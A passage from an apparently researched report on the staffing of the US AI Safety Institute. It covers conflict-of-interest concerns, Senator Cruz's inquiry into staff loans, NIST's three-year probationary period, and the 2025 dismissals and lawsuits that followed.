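AISI could not approve or block a model, which limited the favors its officials could do for a company. But its tests had some value to developers. Reich said in 2025 that the tests let companies credibly claim they were not "grading our own homework," and might help protect them from liability after an accident. He and his colleagues worried that the public would mistake the institute for a safety certification agency. A tester could therefore have helped a former employer by going easy on it, although none of Christiano's critics cited a case of this.

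He renewed his ties to OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that he was joining its board and its safety and security committee. He would also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation described him as still working at CAISI, AISI's successor, but Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government role as a past one.

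The criminal conflict-of-interest law also covers organizations that an official serves as a director or is negotiating to join. If Christiano stayed at CAISI, he would probably have to keep out of any testing that could affect OpenAI's finances. If he left, he could not represent OpenAI to the government on specific cases he had worked on at CAISI. Critics in 2024 had focused on what he might bring from the industry, but an official's hopes of a future job can also create a conflict.

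### Senator Cruz's letter

On July 1, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Raimondo asking how her department had staffed its AI work. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) has published the letter, whose later pages are misdated 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he also wrote to the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department.

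The order had told agencies to take more than 100 actions, and in April the White House said that they had finished everything due within 180 days. Yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz asked who had done the work, and suggested that it might have been people on IPA assignments. Because agencies did not have to report these assignments to OPM, he wrote, they could get talent "at no cost while avoiding oversight and transparency." He feared that outside groups were using the assignments to shape federal policy.

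The hiring figures are weak evidence for this. Existing employees could have done most of the work on top of their other duties. Ben Buchanan of the White House had told Axios that they were doing so, and Cruz himself listed this as a possible explanation. Loans were also rare at the four agencies GAO studied, where borrowed staff made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce in any year from 2016 to 2020. The share could have been much higher at a new institute of 20 or 25 people, but that would still explain little of the work done across the whole government.

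Cruz wrote that some officials who might receive companies' confidential data were "closely tied" to the firms that dominated the industry, and in a footnote he gave Christiano's former job at OpenAI as an example. He did not claim that Christiano was on loan, that OpenAI was paying him or that he had misused any data. But because the letter was mostly about loaned staff, a reader could easily think Christiano was on loan too. In the footnote, Cruz also called him the head of the institute, but Elizabeth Kelly held that job.

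In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the inquiry, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, Cruz's office went further than the letter and questioned whether the administration was using the Act to hire "Big Tech AI employees" temporarily. Companies cannot lend employees under the Act, but a technology billionaire can give money to a nonprofit that lends someone to the government.

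Cruz gave Commerce until July 15 to provide:

- a list of everyone working there under the IPA or similar programs, with each person's title, office and duties and a copy of any written agreement;
- the number of people it had hired for AI work since October 2023, with their roles and the share of their time that went to AI;
- the number of existing employees who had taken on AI work or moved to it full time.

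A full reply to the letter would have settled many open questions about AISI's staff, including the terms of Russell's loan from USC. Commerce does not appear to have published one, and Cruz complained that it had not responded to earlier questions from committee staff either. Axios wrote that a lengthy investigation might follow if Republicans won the Senate that November. They did, and Cruz became the committee's chairman. But when the *Washington Examiner* returned to the subject in April 2026, it relied on documents from a freedom of information request, and Cruz's office did not respond to its questions.

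### Why nobody could count the loans

Cruz based his point about reporting on GAO's 2022 review, which found a slightly narrower gap. Agencies had to report people on IPA appointments to OPM, but not those on IPA details. All of the loans at the four agencies in the review were details, so none had to be reported. Energy told GAO that it had brought in 53 people between fiscal 2016 and June 2019, but OPM's database showed only one.

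GAO recommended that OPM collect complete figures. OPM refused, saying that new reporting rules would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the program, and that agencies already kept accurate records. GAO replied that OPM could ask for those records at regular intervals, as its own auditors had done. OPM already had the power to request such reports. In the *Appendix* to its fiscal 2026 budget, which lists open recommendations, OPM still disagreed and planned no corrective action.

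Cruz was right that nobody outside the agencies could easily find out how many people were on loan. But "avoiding oversight" overstates the problem, since each loan needs a written agreement and ethics law applies throughout. It would be fairer to say that each agency handled oversight internally, where Congress and the public could not readily check it.

The Department of Energy has tighter controls on staff loans that outsiders pay for. Its notice to its laboratories, *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval*, requires the Secretary's approval when a laboratory covers more than 20 percent of the cost of lending someone to another agency. Such a rule would cover loans that are free to the receiving agency, but this one applies only to the department's own laboratories, not to universities such as Stanford.

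### Philanthropic money at Commerce

Cruz's most serious charge about Commerce concerned Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who, with his wife Cari Tuna, provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Citing a March 2024 *New York Post* article, Cruz wrote that Moskovitz was using IPA loans to pay fellows in AI roles at Commerce, the Defense Department and the National Security Council, and concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside." Cruz did not name a fellow at Commerce, say whether any of them worked at NIST, or identify a decision that a fellow changed, so his letter shows at most that influence on AISI was possible.

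A donor's grant to an organization that lends staff does not prove that the donor paid for a particular loan. In the 53 loan agreements GAO reviewed from four agencies, the government most often reimbursed all or most of the person's salary. Energy asked lenders to contribute at least 15 percent, and they did so on seven loans, saving the department an average of $33,000 per loan. GAO's sample was not representative, but it suggests that Reich's free loan was unusual.

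The link can be indirect, as with Buchanan's own loan to the White House, which the Washington Examiner covered in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown University paid his salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. His research center at Georgetown had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic, which later supported the chip export controls Buchanan had helped design.

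Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the President and senior White House staff. The *Examiner* itself cautioned that his ties did not mean donors dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Even in this much better documented case, the evidence shows shared interests but does not show that a donor changed a decision.

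In December 2023, before NIST had named any of AISI's leaders, members of both parties on the House Science Committee criticized NIST's lack of transparency about research grants connected with the institute, including a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. According to VentureBeat, they objected that NIST had not announced a competitive process. Their complaint was about how NIST chose its partners and did not depend on showing that RAND would give biased advice.

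The same complaint can apply to staff loans. GAO found that agencies usually arranged them through existing professional relationships, without advertising. This made loans quick, but it also let a group of colleagues bring in like-minded people without any donor asking them to.

The main defense of borrowing staff is that their skills were hard to find elsewhere. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that borrowing brought in technical experts they would otherwise have struggled to get, including some of the best in their fields. University researchers liked working on a large federal project without giving up tenure. In AI safety the choice was even narrower, because research groups outside the companies often relied on the same few donors. Speaking at FAR.AI in 2025, Reich asked his audience whether the organization had Open Philanthropy money and said this was "a good bet" for groups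 of its kind. A rule against hiring anyone with a link to the companies or to that foundation would have excluded a large part of the field.

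## New appointments and NIST's long probationary period

Senator Cruz asked mainly about people on loan, but by early 2025 most of AISI's staff were probably NIST's own employees. Even those with permanent jobs could be easy to dismiss while on probation, which can last up to three years for a scientist at NIST.

### Pay bands and direct hire

NIST has used its own personnel rules since January 1988. Congress had ordered a five-year experiment in how the agency hired and paid its staff, and extended it indefinitely in 1996, according to the Federal Register (1997). The rules, called the Alternative Personnel Management System, divide most NIST jobs into four career paths: scientists and engineers, technicians, administrative professionals and support staff. Computer scientists are in the same path as physicists and chemists.

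Within each path, a pay band usually covers two or more grades of the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, which gives managers more room to offer a good starting salary. Raises depend on annual performance ratings. *Alternative Personnel Systems*, NIST's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, cites an OPM evaluation covering 1988 to 1995, long before AI companies began to outbid the agency for specialists. OPM found that NIST was more competitive for talent and kept more of its top performers than a comparison group.

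Direct-hire authority lets NIST skip veterans' preference and competitive ranking, though it still has to advertise the job. NIST tested the authority from January 2011 and made it permanent in August 2012, after arguing that candidates were in severely short supply and analyzing the effect on veterans. The notice, NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012), left out three scientific and engineering occupations, including IT management. NIST added all three in April 2019, according to its *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2019). Adding IT management was useful for AI work, since 12 of the 44 posts in NIST's fiscal 2025 budget request were for IT specialists.

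NIST has not published how many of AISI's staff it appointed by direct hire. It probably used direct hire often, because AISI needed the kind of people the authority covers and NIST had used it for about half of its appointments in fiscal 2020 and 2021. Direct hire could also explain why one of VentureBeat's sources thought NIST had rushed Christiano's appointment, although VentureBeat did not report which authority NIST used.

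A term appointment expires on its end date, so NIST does not have to dismiss the employee. Until then, a term employee can have more protection against dismissal than a permanent colleague, because term appointments normally begin with a one-year trial period instead of NIST's longer probation. Direct hire speeds up recruitment but does not shorten probation.

### What employees lack during probation

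The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears appeals from federal employees whom agencies have dismissed. In a report to Congress, MSPB's *Navigating the Probationary Period after Van Wersch and McCormick* (2006), the board listed the protections that an employee has once the appointment is final:

- the agency can act only for a cause that will "promote the efficiency of the service";
- it must give at least 30 days' written notice, with reasons;
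- the employee has at least seven days to reply, with evidence, and can have a lawyer;
- the agency must explain its decision in writing, and the employee can appeal to the board.

An employee on probation ordinarily has none of these protections. Under the rules in force until April 2025, an agency that dismissed a probationer for poor work or conduct had to explain its conclusions in writing, but could do so on the day of the dismissal. The probationer could appeal only on narrow grounds, chiefly discrimination based on party politics or marital status.

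The board defended probation as the last stage of hiring and one of the most reliable ways to assess a candidate, because supervisors can watch the person do the actual job. It also found that supervisors are much less likely to remove a poor performer who has full appeal rights. Probation lasts one year for most permanent federal jobs.

NIST has allowed probationary periods of up to three years for scientists and engineers since its personnel experiment began, on the grounds that research results are hard to judge after one year. The Department of Agriculture says its research service set a three-year period for its research scientists for the same reason.

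The argument fits AISI's work less well. A physicist may need years to build an instrument and take measurements, but AISI's staff had to produce guidance within months and test models around the time of their release. Conrad Stosz spent only four months on loan before AISI took him on full time. AISI managers could probably judge most new employees within a year.

### How two court cases weakened the three-year period

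Federal law gives full protection to employees in the competitive service, which covers most civilian jobs, if they either are not on probation or have completed a year of continuous service in a job that is not a short temporary one. OPM and the board had long assumed that the second condition applied only to people whose jobs had no probationary period. Under that reading, a NIST scientist in the second year of probation had no right to a full appeal.

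The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this reading in *Van Wersch v. Department of Health & Human Services* (1999). The department had hired Monique Van Wersch as a clerk-typist through a program for people with severe disabilities. Her job was in the excepted service, which has its own hiring rules and for which the law required two years of service instead of one. The department dismissed her for alleged misconduct after two years and eight months in the post. The judges agreed that she was still on probation, but held that she could appeal because she had served more than two years. They saw a "compelling argument" that Congress had not intended this result, but they found the word "or" clear and left it to Congress to change the law.

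*McCormick v. Department of the Air Force* (2002) extended this reasoning to the competitive service. Ann McCormick had finished her probation at the health department years before she moved to the Air Force in August 1999. The Air Force put her on a new one-year probation and dismissed her after less than six months. The Federal Circuit held that she had full rights because her continuous government service across both jobs was longer than a year. In *McCormick v. Department of the Air Force* (2003), the court declined to reconsider that decision, and one judge explained that *Van Wersch* had bound the panel.

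The rulings made little difference for new recruits at most agencies, because they completed a year of service just as their one-year probation ended. At NIST, a scientist could now gain full rights after one year while formally remaining on probation for two more. NIST could still use the extra two years to assess the scientist, but it had lost the power to dismiss them easily, which had made the longer probation useful.

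In 2006 the board urged Congress to amend the law so that nobody on probation would have full appeal rights. OPM accepted the court's reading the next year, when its director told agencies that some probationers now had these rights (Springer, 2007, *Change in Employee Coverage Under Adverse Action Procedures*).

### The 2012 waivers

NIST restored the longer period through its own personnel system. The law that created the system had let NIST try arrangements that ordinary personnel law would forbid, and NIST recorded the exceptions in a list of waivers. On June 19, 2012, NIST replaced the list in another Federal Register notice, *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012).

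NIST first restated why it wanted up to three years, and explained that the two court decisions had limited its ability to use them. It then waived the provisions that stood in the way, but only for the scientific and engineering career path. The waivers cover scientists in both the competitive and the excepted service, and they have three main effects:

- **Full rights:** a scientist on probation no longer gains them by completing one or two years of service, which reverses the effect of *Van Wersch* and *McCormick* at NIST.
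- **Length:** the government-wide rules that set probation at one year do not apply.
- **Limited appeals:** a scientist on probation cannot use even the narrow appeal to the board that other probationers had.

NIST did not waive the rule requiring a written explanation, so a scientist it dismissed for poor work in early 2025 would have been entitled to know the reasons but could not have challenged them before the board.

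The waivers can also affect experienced officials. After *McCormick*, someone with several years in government could usually keep full appeal rights while serving a new probationary period at another agency. Someone who moved to a scientific post at NIST would lose those rights until the new probation ended. An official like Stosz, who came from OMB, could therefore have had less protection after joining AISI, depending on the type of post and appointment.

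The notice took effect the day NIST published it, and a 30-day comment period followed. It allows a probationary period of "up to" three years, and the operating procedures in NIST (2007) refer to one to three years, so some scientists may serve less than the maximum. Administrative and support staff have the ordinary one-year period. AISI's operations staff, and perhaps some of its policy staff, could therefore have finished probation well before its computer scientists.

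NIST's amendments of August 2012 and April 2019 dealt with direct hire and did not change the three-year probationary period, so it was still in place when AISI began hiring.

### What the April 2025 order changed

On April 24, 2025, President Trump signed an order that replaced the government's general rules on probation. Until then, probationers who weren't dismissed by their last day of probation automatically became regular employees. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (2025), the job ends on that day unless the agency certifies in the final 30 days that keeping the employee "advances the public interest." The employee has to make the case for staying, and the agency can consider its own needs and goals as well as the employee's performance and conduct.

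A new employee can now lose the job if a manager does nothing before the deadline, whereas inaction used to mean the employee stayed. If the agency misses the deadline through an administrative error, its head has 30 days to ask OPM to reinstate the person. The order also removed the agency's duty to explain a dismissal, so it now has to give a probationer only written notice of the job's end date.

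The certification requirement took effect on July 23, 2025, after AISI had become CAISI. *Updated Guidance on President Trump's Executive Order Strengthening Probationary Periods* (Hinton, 2025) advised agencies not to leave the decision to a probationer's immediate supervisor. It recommended an official at least one level higher, ideally a political appointee or a senior executive. At CAISI, the person who decides whether to keep a scientist may therefore know little about the quality of that scientist's tests.

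NIST's three-year probationary period very probably survives the order, which sets a one-year period for most permanent jobs. OPM told agencies that existing waivers for longer periods in personnel experiments carry over, because the new rule repeats the language that those agencies had waived. Hinton did not name NIST, but NIST's personnel system began as an experiment of this kind.

The rules on appeals took longer to settle. According to GAO, OPM held that dismissed probationers had no right to appeal until OPM issued a final rule. In December 2025 it proposed a rule under which OPM, instead of the board, would decide these appeals. Federal News Network's *OPM tees up more changes for probationary federal employees* (2025) reported that OPM argued the board's procedures were needlessly complex and that agencies should have "great flexibility" in dismissing people on probation.

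The final rule came into force on September 2, 2026. According to a guide to the rule, OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals*, new permanent employees in the competitive service can appeal to OPM only if they have served less than a year. A NIST scientist in the second or third year of probation is past that limit but still cannot go to the board because of the 2012 waivers. Such a scientist appears to have no ordinary appeal to either body, and so fewer appeal rights than a new recruit. The scientist can still use other routes, such as a complaint of racial or sex discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

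### A scientist appointed in April 2024

Suppose NIST appointed a computer scientist with no earlier federal service to a permanent job at AISI on April 15, 2024, the day before Raimondo announced the new leaders, and applied the full three-year probationary period. The table compares this with a one-year period.

| Date | Time served | One-year period | NIST's three-year period |
|---|---|---|---|
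| February 19, 2025: NIST staff expect dismissals | 10 months | On probation | On probation |
| April 14, 2025 | 1 year | Last day of probation | On probation |
| April 24, 2025: the President signs the order | Just over 1 year | Completed 10 days earlier | On probation |
| June 2025: AISI becomes CAISI | About 14 months | Completed | On probation, with about 22 months left |
| April 14, 2027 | 3 years | Completed | Last day of probation |

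In February 2025, NIST's special rule made little difference to the scientist's risk of dismissal. A recruit with ten months' service would have been on probation at almost any federal agency, and AISI was too new to have many people with longer service. By June, the scientist would have had full protection under a one-year probationary period, and was still on probation only because of NIST's rule.

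Under NIST's three-year probationary period, a scientist who joined from outside government in 2024 could still be on probation in December 2026, and scientists who take the posts that CAISI advertised in 2026 could remain on probation until 2029. With a one-year period, most of the people hired in 2024 would have gained full protection at different times during 2025, so the number who could be dismissed as probationers would have fallen each month.

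In the example, CAISI's managers would have to certify the scientist between mid-March and April 14, 2027. If they didn't, the job would end three years after the scientist accepted it, although NIST had called the appointment permanent.

### How many of AISI's staff were on probation

In March 2025, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (reposted by the think tank FAI with the date March 6) that "virtually all" of AISI's staff were probationary, but that the threat to dismiss them had not been carried out. He gave no figures or source for the share. He wanted the government to keep the institute and increase its funding, so he had some reason to emphasize how vulnerable it was.

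The institute's short history supports him. AISI had no named leaders until February 7, 2024, and Rob Reich thought he was about the fifth person to join when he arrived that April. If he was right, on February 19, 2025, all but a handful of the staff had been there for about ten months or less. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) described AISI as a target of the mass firings of probationary employees, and its sources expected the cuts to leave the institute "gutted," according to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*. People inside NIST would be unlikely to expect that if only a few of AISI's staff were on probation.

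"Virtually all" was probably still a little too high for the whole team. Earlier service in the same agency and line of work counts toward probation. Elham Tabassi had worked at NIST for years before AISI existed, and Mark Latonero had worked there before his time at the White House. Adam Russell was on loan from USC. Ball also included people who had transferred between agencies, but a transfer alone does not restart probation for someone who has already completed it. A new appointment can, as McCormick's did.

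The description is most convincing for the technical staff AISI hired from outside government in 2024. They were on probation whether their probationary period lasted one year or three, and the institute depended on them to test models.

### Staff with different exit rules

Dismissing probationary employees does not directly affect someone on an IPA detail, who has no federal appointment to lose. If an official on detail from another agency is still on probation at their home agency, that agency can dismiss them while they are working at NIST.

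Term employees also have little protection against dismissal in their first year. After that, they normally have full rights until the appointment expires, so a term scientist hired in April 2024 could have been safer from dismissal in June 2025 than a permanent colleague who started on the same day. People on short temporary appointments have much less security and, in the Commerce Department's words, "serve at the will of the agency."

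The order changes if an agency cuts jobs through a formal layoff, which federal law calls a reduction in force. The Department of Commerce's *Reduction in Force (RIF), Transfer of Function, and Furlough Policy Handbook* (2025), which covers NIST, ranks employees first by type of appointment, then by veterans' preference, length of service and performance. Even permanent employees on probation rank above all term employees. The agency must normally give 60 days' notice, and some permanent employees can move into a job held by someone with a lower rank.

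A permanent scientist on probation would therefore outrank a term scientist in a layoff, even one who had worked at NIST longer. But a layoff takes months of planning and needs the department's approval. Dismissing people on probation is quicker, and in that case the permanent scientist is easier to remove.

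## The dismissals threatened in February 2025 and those carried out

On February 19, 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, which would have removed most of AISI's staff. Twelve days later, NIST dismissed 73 people, none of them technical staff.

### The January memo

Charles Ezell, the acting director of OPM, wrote to the heads of all federal agencies on January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term. *Guidance on Probationary Periods, Administrative Leave and Details* (Ezell, 2025) gave them four days to send OPM a list of employees on probation and said they should "promptly determine" whether to keep those employees. It described probation as a tool for assessing performance and managing staffing levels.

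Ezell's request covered people with less than a year in the competitive service, or less than two in the excepted service. This would have left out many NIST scientists in the second or third year of the agency's longer probationary period. It made little difference at AISI because nearly everyone there was new.

The memo did not order any dismissals, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) later found that OPM had "issued and enforced" a directive to fire probationary employees who were not "mission critical." OPM wanted updated lists as often as once a day. On February 13, it instructed agencies in writing to start the dismissals and finish them by February 17, according to Government Executive's *Some agencies are still firing probationers while others have recalled theirs* (2025). NIST missed that deadline.

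Ezell revised the memo on March 4, the day after NIST's dismissals. He added a paragraph stating that OPM was not directing agencies to take specific performance-based actions and that the agencies made those decisions themselves. He also removed the words about staffing levels, which were awkward for the government in court because an agency that dismisses people to reduce its numbers is arguably carrying out a layoff, which requires notice and other procedures. In a cover note, OPM mentioned the lawsuits and denied ever having directed the dismissals.

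### The plan to cut 497 people

Axios, citing unnamed sources, gave the most detailed account of the plan. It reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff in its CHIPS offices, which run the CHIPS Act's semiconductor programs. Axios gave no figure for AISI but wrote that the cuts meant the institute "is gutted." This was a forecast, despite the present tense, because the same article described employees as "bracing" to be fired.

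Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a less definite account. Some employees had received verbal notice that day, but some sources said officials had not made a final decision on the scope of the cuts. The article said AISI's staff "could also face cuts." On March 3 it was still unclear whether the administration would go ahead with the cuts, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Week of March 3, 2025* (2025).

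The plan would have cut about 15 percent of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The figure of 497 may have been close to the total number of probationary employees, because Axios' sources said that all of them expected to lose their jobs. If so, it was a count of the people NIST could dismiss most easily, and managers had not yet chosen among them.

### The 73 dismissals of March 3

NIST had planned the dismissals for Friday, February 28. A source told Government Executive that NIST paused them because a federal judge in California had ruled against OPM the day before. The source said NIST resumed on Monday, March 3, and dismissed 73 people. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same total. Axios did too, and added that none of those dismissed were technical staff.

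| | Plan reported on February 19 | Dismissals on March 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 497 | 73 |
| Postdocs | 74 | None, if "technical staff" includes postdocs |
| CHIPS offices | 57% of incentive staff, 67% of research staff | 42 people |
| AISI | "Gutted," according to Axios | No technical staff, and no other dismissals known |

NIST therefore dismissed about 15 percent of the number in the reported plan, or about 2 percent of its workforce.

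The CHIPS offices lost the most people, but probably not the two-thirds of their staff that one dismissed employee said had lost their jobs that Monday. The office that handled the financing had about 140 employees, so 42 people could not have been two-thirds of the whole program. SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025) cited a Reuters report that 60 of the 140 had left over the previous week, a figure that may include resignations.

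None of these reports identifies where the other 31 people worked. A few could have been AISI operations or policy staff, but no AISI employee is publicly known to have been among the 73, and Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition." AISI probably lost very few people in the March dismissals, if any, and it kept the staff who tested models.

Evidence from March contradicts some later accounts, which treat the planned cut as if NIST had carried it out and conclude that AISI lost most of its technical staff. The mistake is easy to make because much of the commentary was written in the twelve days between the first reports and the dismissals. On February 21, for example, Frazier was already writing about "soon-to-be former NIST staff." He also wrote that President Trump had announced the plan to dismiss 497 people, although the figure came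 from Axios' unnamed sources.

### Why the plan shrank

Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department appears to have explained the difference between the 497 dismissals threatened and the 73 carried out. The best-documented reason, reported by Axios, is that NIST kept some CHIPS employees because the government was still paying out money to companies, but this explains only part of the difference. The California ruling delayed the dismissals by a weekend, but there is no evidence that it reduced their number.

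NIST may also have classed its technical staff as "mission critical," which would have exempted them under OPM's directive. This would explain why none of them were dismissed, but no public document confirms that NIST did so.

Political pressure is another possible reason. On February 25, three House Democrats wrote to the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to object to the plan. Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their knowledge of AI at his confirmation hearing (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). He may have been open to the Democrats' argument, though nobody has reported that he intervened. The revised OPM memo and the industry groups' letters came after March 3, so they could have discouraged a second round of dismissals but cannot explain the size of the first.

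Like NIST, the Commerce Department as a whole kept most of its probationary staff. It dismissed 791 of roughly 9,000 probationary employees, or about 9 percent, according to court filings cited in States Newsroom's *Fired fed workers won their jobs back, but many linger* (2025). Bloomberg's sources had said in February that the scope of the cuts was undecided, so the larger number may never have been a final plan.

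### The court cases

In the February ruling in California, in a lawsuit by federal employee unions and other groups, Judge William Alsup held that OPM had no authority to dismiss employees at other agencies. His order named six agencies, none of them in the Commerce Department, so it did not cover NIST. A dismissed employee complained to Government Executive that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it."

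A second lawsuit did cover NIST. A group of states sued Commerce and other agencies in Maryland on March 6, and a week later Judge James Bredar ordered 18 agencies to take back the employees they had dismissed. The American Institute of Physics' *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) listed NIST among the agencies covered. According to FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements*, Bredar reasoned that the government had carried out layoffs while claiming to dismiss people for poor performance, so it should have followed the layoff rules, which include giving states notice of large cuts.

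Commerce complied on March 17. Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025) reported that the department reinstated its dismissed employees but put most of them on paid administrative leave. The Fourth Circuit appeals court suspended the Maryland order on April 9. A day earlier, the Supreme Court had blocked an order in the California case that required six other agencies to reinstate staff. Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025) noted that the justices ruled on whether the groups behind the case could sue, not on whether the dismissals were lawful.

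On April 10, Commerce told the employees that it was restoring their dismissals, effective on the original dates. The Maryland case ended in September 2025, when the Fourth Circuit held that the states had no standing to sue and told the lower court to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Maryland v. United States Department of Agriculture*.

The California case had by then expanded to include Commerce. On September 12, 2025, Alsup ruled that OPM had unlawfully directed the dismissals. Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* reported that he did not order the agencies to take people back, because many had found other jobs and many of the old posts no longer existed. The agencies had to correct personnel files and send letters stating that they had not dismissed the employees for poor performance or conduct.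 Commerce added to its letter that it disagreed with the order, and the judge criticized this disclaimer at a later hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Evaded Order to Correct Fired Workers' Record, Judge Says*.

Alsup also made Commerce change the date of the dismissals to April 9, 2025, or later. For example, an employee who started a one-year probationary period at NIST on March 20, 2024, would still have been on probation on the original date of March 3, 2025. By April 9 the probation would have ended, and NIST could no longer have dismissed the employee without the full procedures.

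Commerce found 47 people in this position. It began cancelling their dismissals in December 2025, offered them back pay and let them choose between returning and resigning, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Agency's Opposition to Appellant's Amended Motion for Class Certification* (2026). Thirty-seven agreed to return. Only three of the 47 had worked at NIST. Two resigned, and one went back to work on December 29, almost ten months after the March dismissals.

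The change of date would not have helped a scientist who started the same day but had a three-year probationary period. The three people at NIST had evidently finished their probation within about a year or two, which fits Axios's report that NIST had dismissed no technical staff.

A separate appeal could still help the rest. Four former Commerce employees went to the Merit Systems Protection Board in March 2025, arguing that the dismissals were actually a layoff. In April 2026 the board's chief administrative judge allowed them to represent employees from every part of the department, including NIST, according to Federal Worker Rights' *Department of Commerce probationary employee class action*. The group covers people whom Commerce dismissed in February and March 2025 without assessing them individually, except those who had signed away the right to appeal or had already completed probation.

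Commerce argued that the board had no power to hear most of these claims, because probationary employees can appeal only on narrow grounds. Similar groups from the Departments of Homeland Security and the Interior have taken their cases to the Federal Circuit, where their lawyers at Gupta Wessler filed the *Brief of Petitioners* (2026). The court's decision could affect the Commerce case too.

### Leaders who left without a dismissal

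AISI's best-documented losses in early 2025 were among its leaders. Rob Reich's loan from Stanford ended on January 17. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, announced in early February that she was leaving, about two weeks before the first reports of the planned cuts. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, also left in early 2025. A cut to probationary staff was unlikely to have affected her, because she had worked at NIST for many years.

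These three were among the seven leaders Commerce Secretary Raimondo named in 2024. Adam Russell has also left, on a date that is not public. NIST's own director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year to lead the American National Standards Institute, a private organization. When the reports of mass dismissals appeared, neither NIST nor AISI had a permanent leader who could argue for keeping the staff.

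The threat of dismissal may have pushed others to leave. Axios pointed out in March that science and technology staff could easily find private-sector jobs and might not want to return to government. Nobody has published a count of resignations from AISI in those months, so the number who left for this reason is unknown.

### The October 2025 layoffs

The administration made further cuts at Commerce during the government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025. The Office of Management and Budget reported about 600 layoffs across the department in a filing, but a Commerce official told Axios the number was closer to 440 and could not explain the difference.

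Fewer than 40 of these layoffs were at NIST. They affected the Manufacturing Extension Partnership and the Baldrige program, which helps businesses stay competitive. The President's budget had proposed ending both programs. A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs in mid-October.

Axios did not report any layoffs at CAISI, AISI's name since June. Unlike the February plan, the October layoffs targeted programs the administration already wanted to close, so length of service mattered less than where a person worked. Sources close to the department still worried about its AI work because it was losing people who knew how its agencies operated. One industry source expected contractors to take over some technical roles permanently.

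### The arguments over the cuts

The administration defended its cuts in general terms and said little about NIST. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) connected the dismissals to a February 11 executive order that aimed to eliminate "waste, bloat, and insularity" in government. NIST did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions about the plan. No official is known to have argued publicly that AISI had too many staff.

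That month, Vice President Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." He was talking about policy, but Axios asked whether the administration was targeting AISI for its work or because its staff were easy to dismiss. The second explanation is more likely, because the plan covered probationary employees across NIST, most of whom did not work on AI safety, and the March dismissals spared the technical staff who did AISI's main work.

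Frazier wrote that supporters of the cuts might argue that removing cautious officials could speed up AI development. He replied that NIST mostly does the technical work of carrying out policies that others set, so its staff were not holding the industry back. This reply is more convincing for NIST's older laboratories than for AISI, which, as Frazier acknowledged, the Biden administration had created to focus on AI's risks. He found cuts there less surprising.

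Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, objected to choosing whom to dismiss by length of service. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), he pointed out that the government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, so most of its experts were bound to be new. He asked the administration to make exceptions for them and called the likely savings "trivial." Dismissing only the institute's probationary staff would have saved less than its budget of roughly $10 million.

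Jim Secreto, who had been Raimondo's deputy chief of staff, told Axios that even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a different AI policy from the Biden administration's, they would need skilled, nonpartisan staff to carry it out. Another former Commerce official warned that the government would know less about the most powerful models and that Lutnick would lose influence over AI policy.

Other critics emphasized competition with China. The three House Democrats warned that the cuts would undermine the CHIPS Act, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called them "a gift to China." Industry groups joined the criticism after the dismissals. The Telecommunications Industry Association and several cybersecurity and technology groups wrote to Lutnick on March 6 about NIST's security standards, and a second coalition, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications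 Industry Association, sent a letter on March 10 about American leadership in AI. Companies that use NIST's standards had their own reasons to want it well staffed, so the opposition included many besides those worried about AI catastrophes.

Some of the criticism exaggerated what was at stake. Frazier compared the loss of "500 AI experts" with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022, but the 497 included many CHIPS employees who worked on subsidies for chip factories. He was more convincing about recruitment, where he expected AI specialists considering government work to have second thoughts because the jobs now looked insecure. That risk remained after NIST kept most of its probationary staff, since candidates had already seen how quickly the agency could prepare to dismiss them. NIST also could not make up for the insecurity with higher pay.

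## From AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

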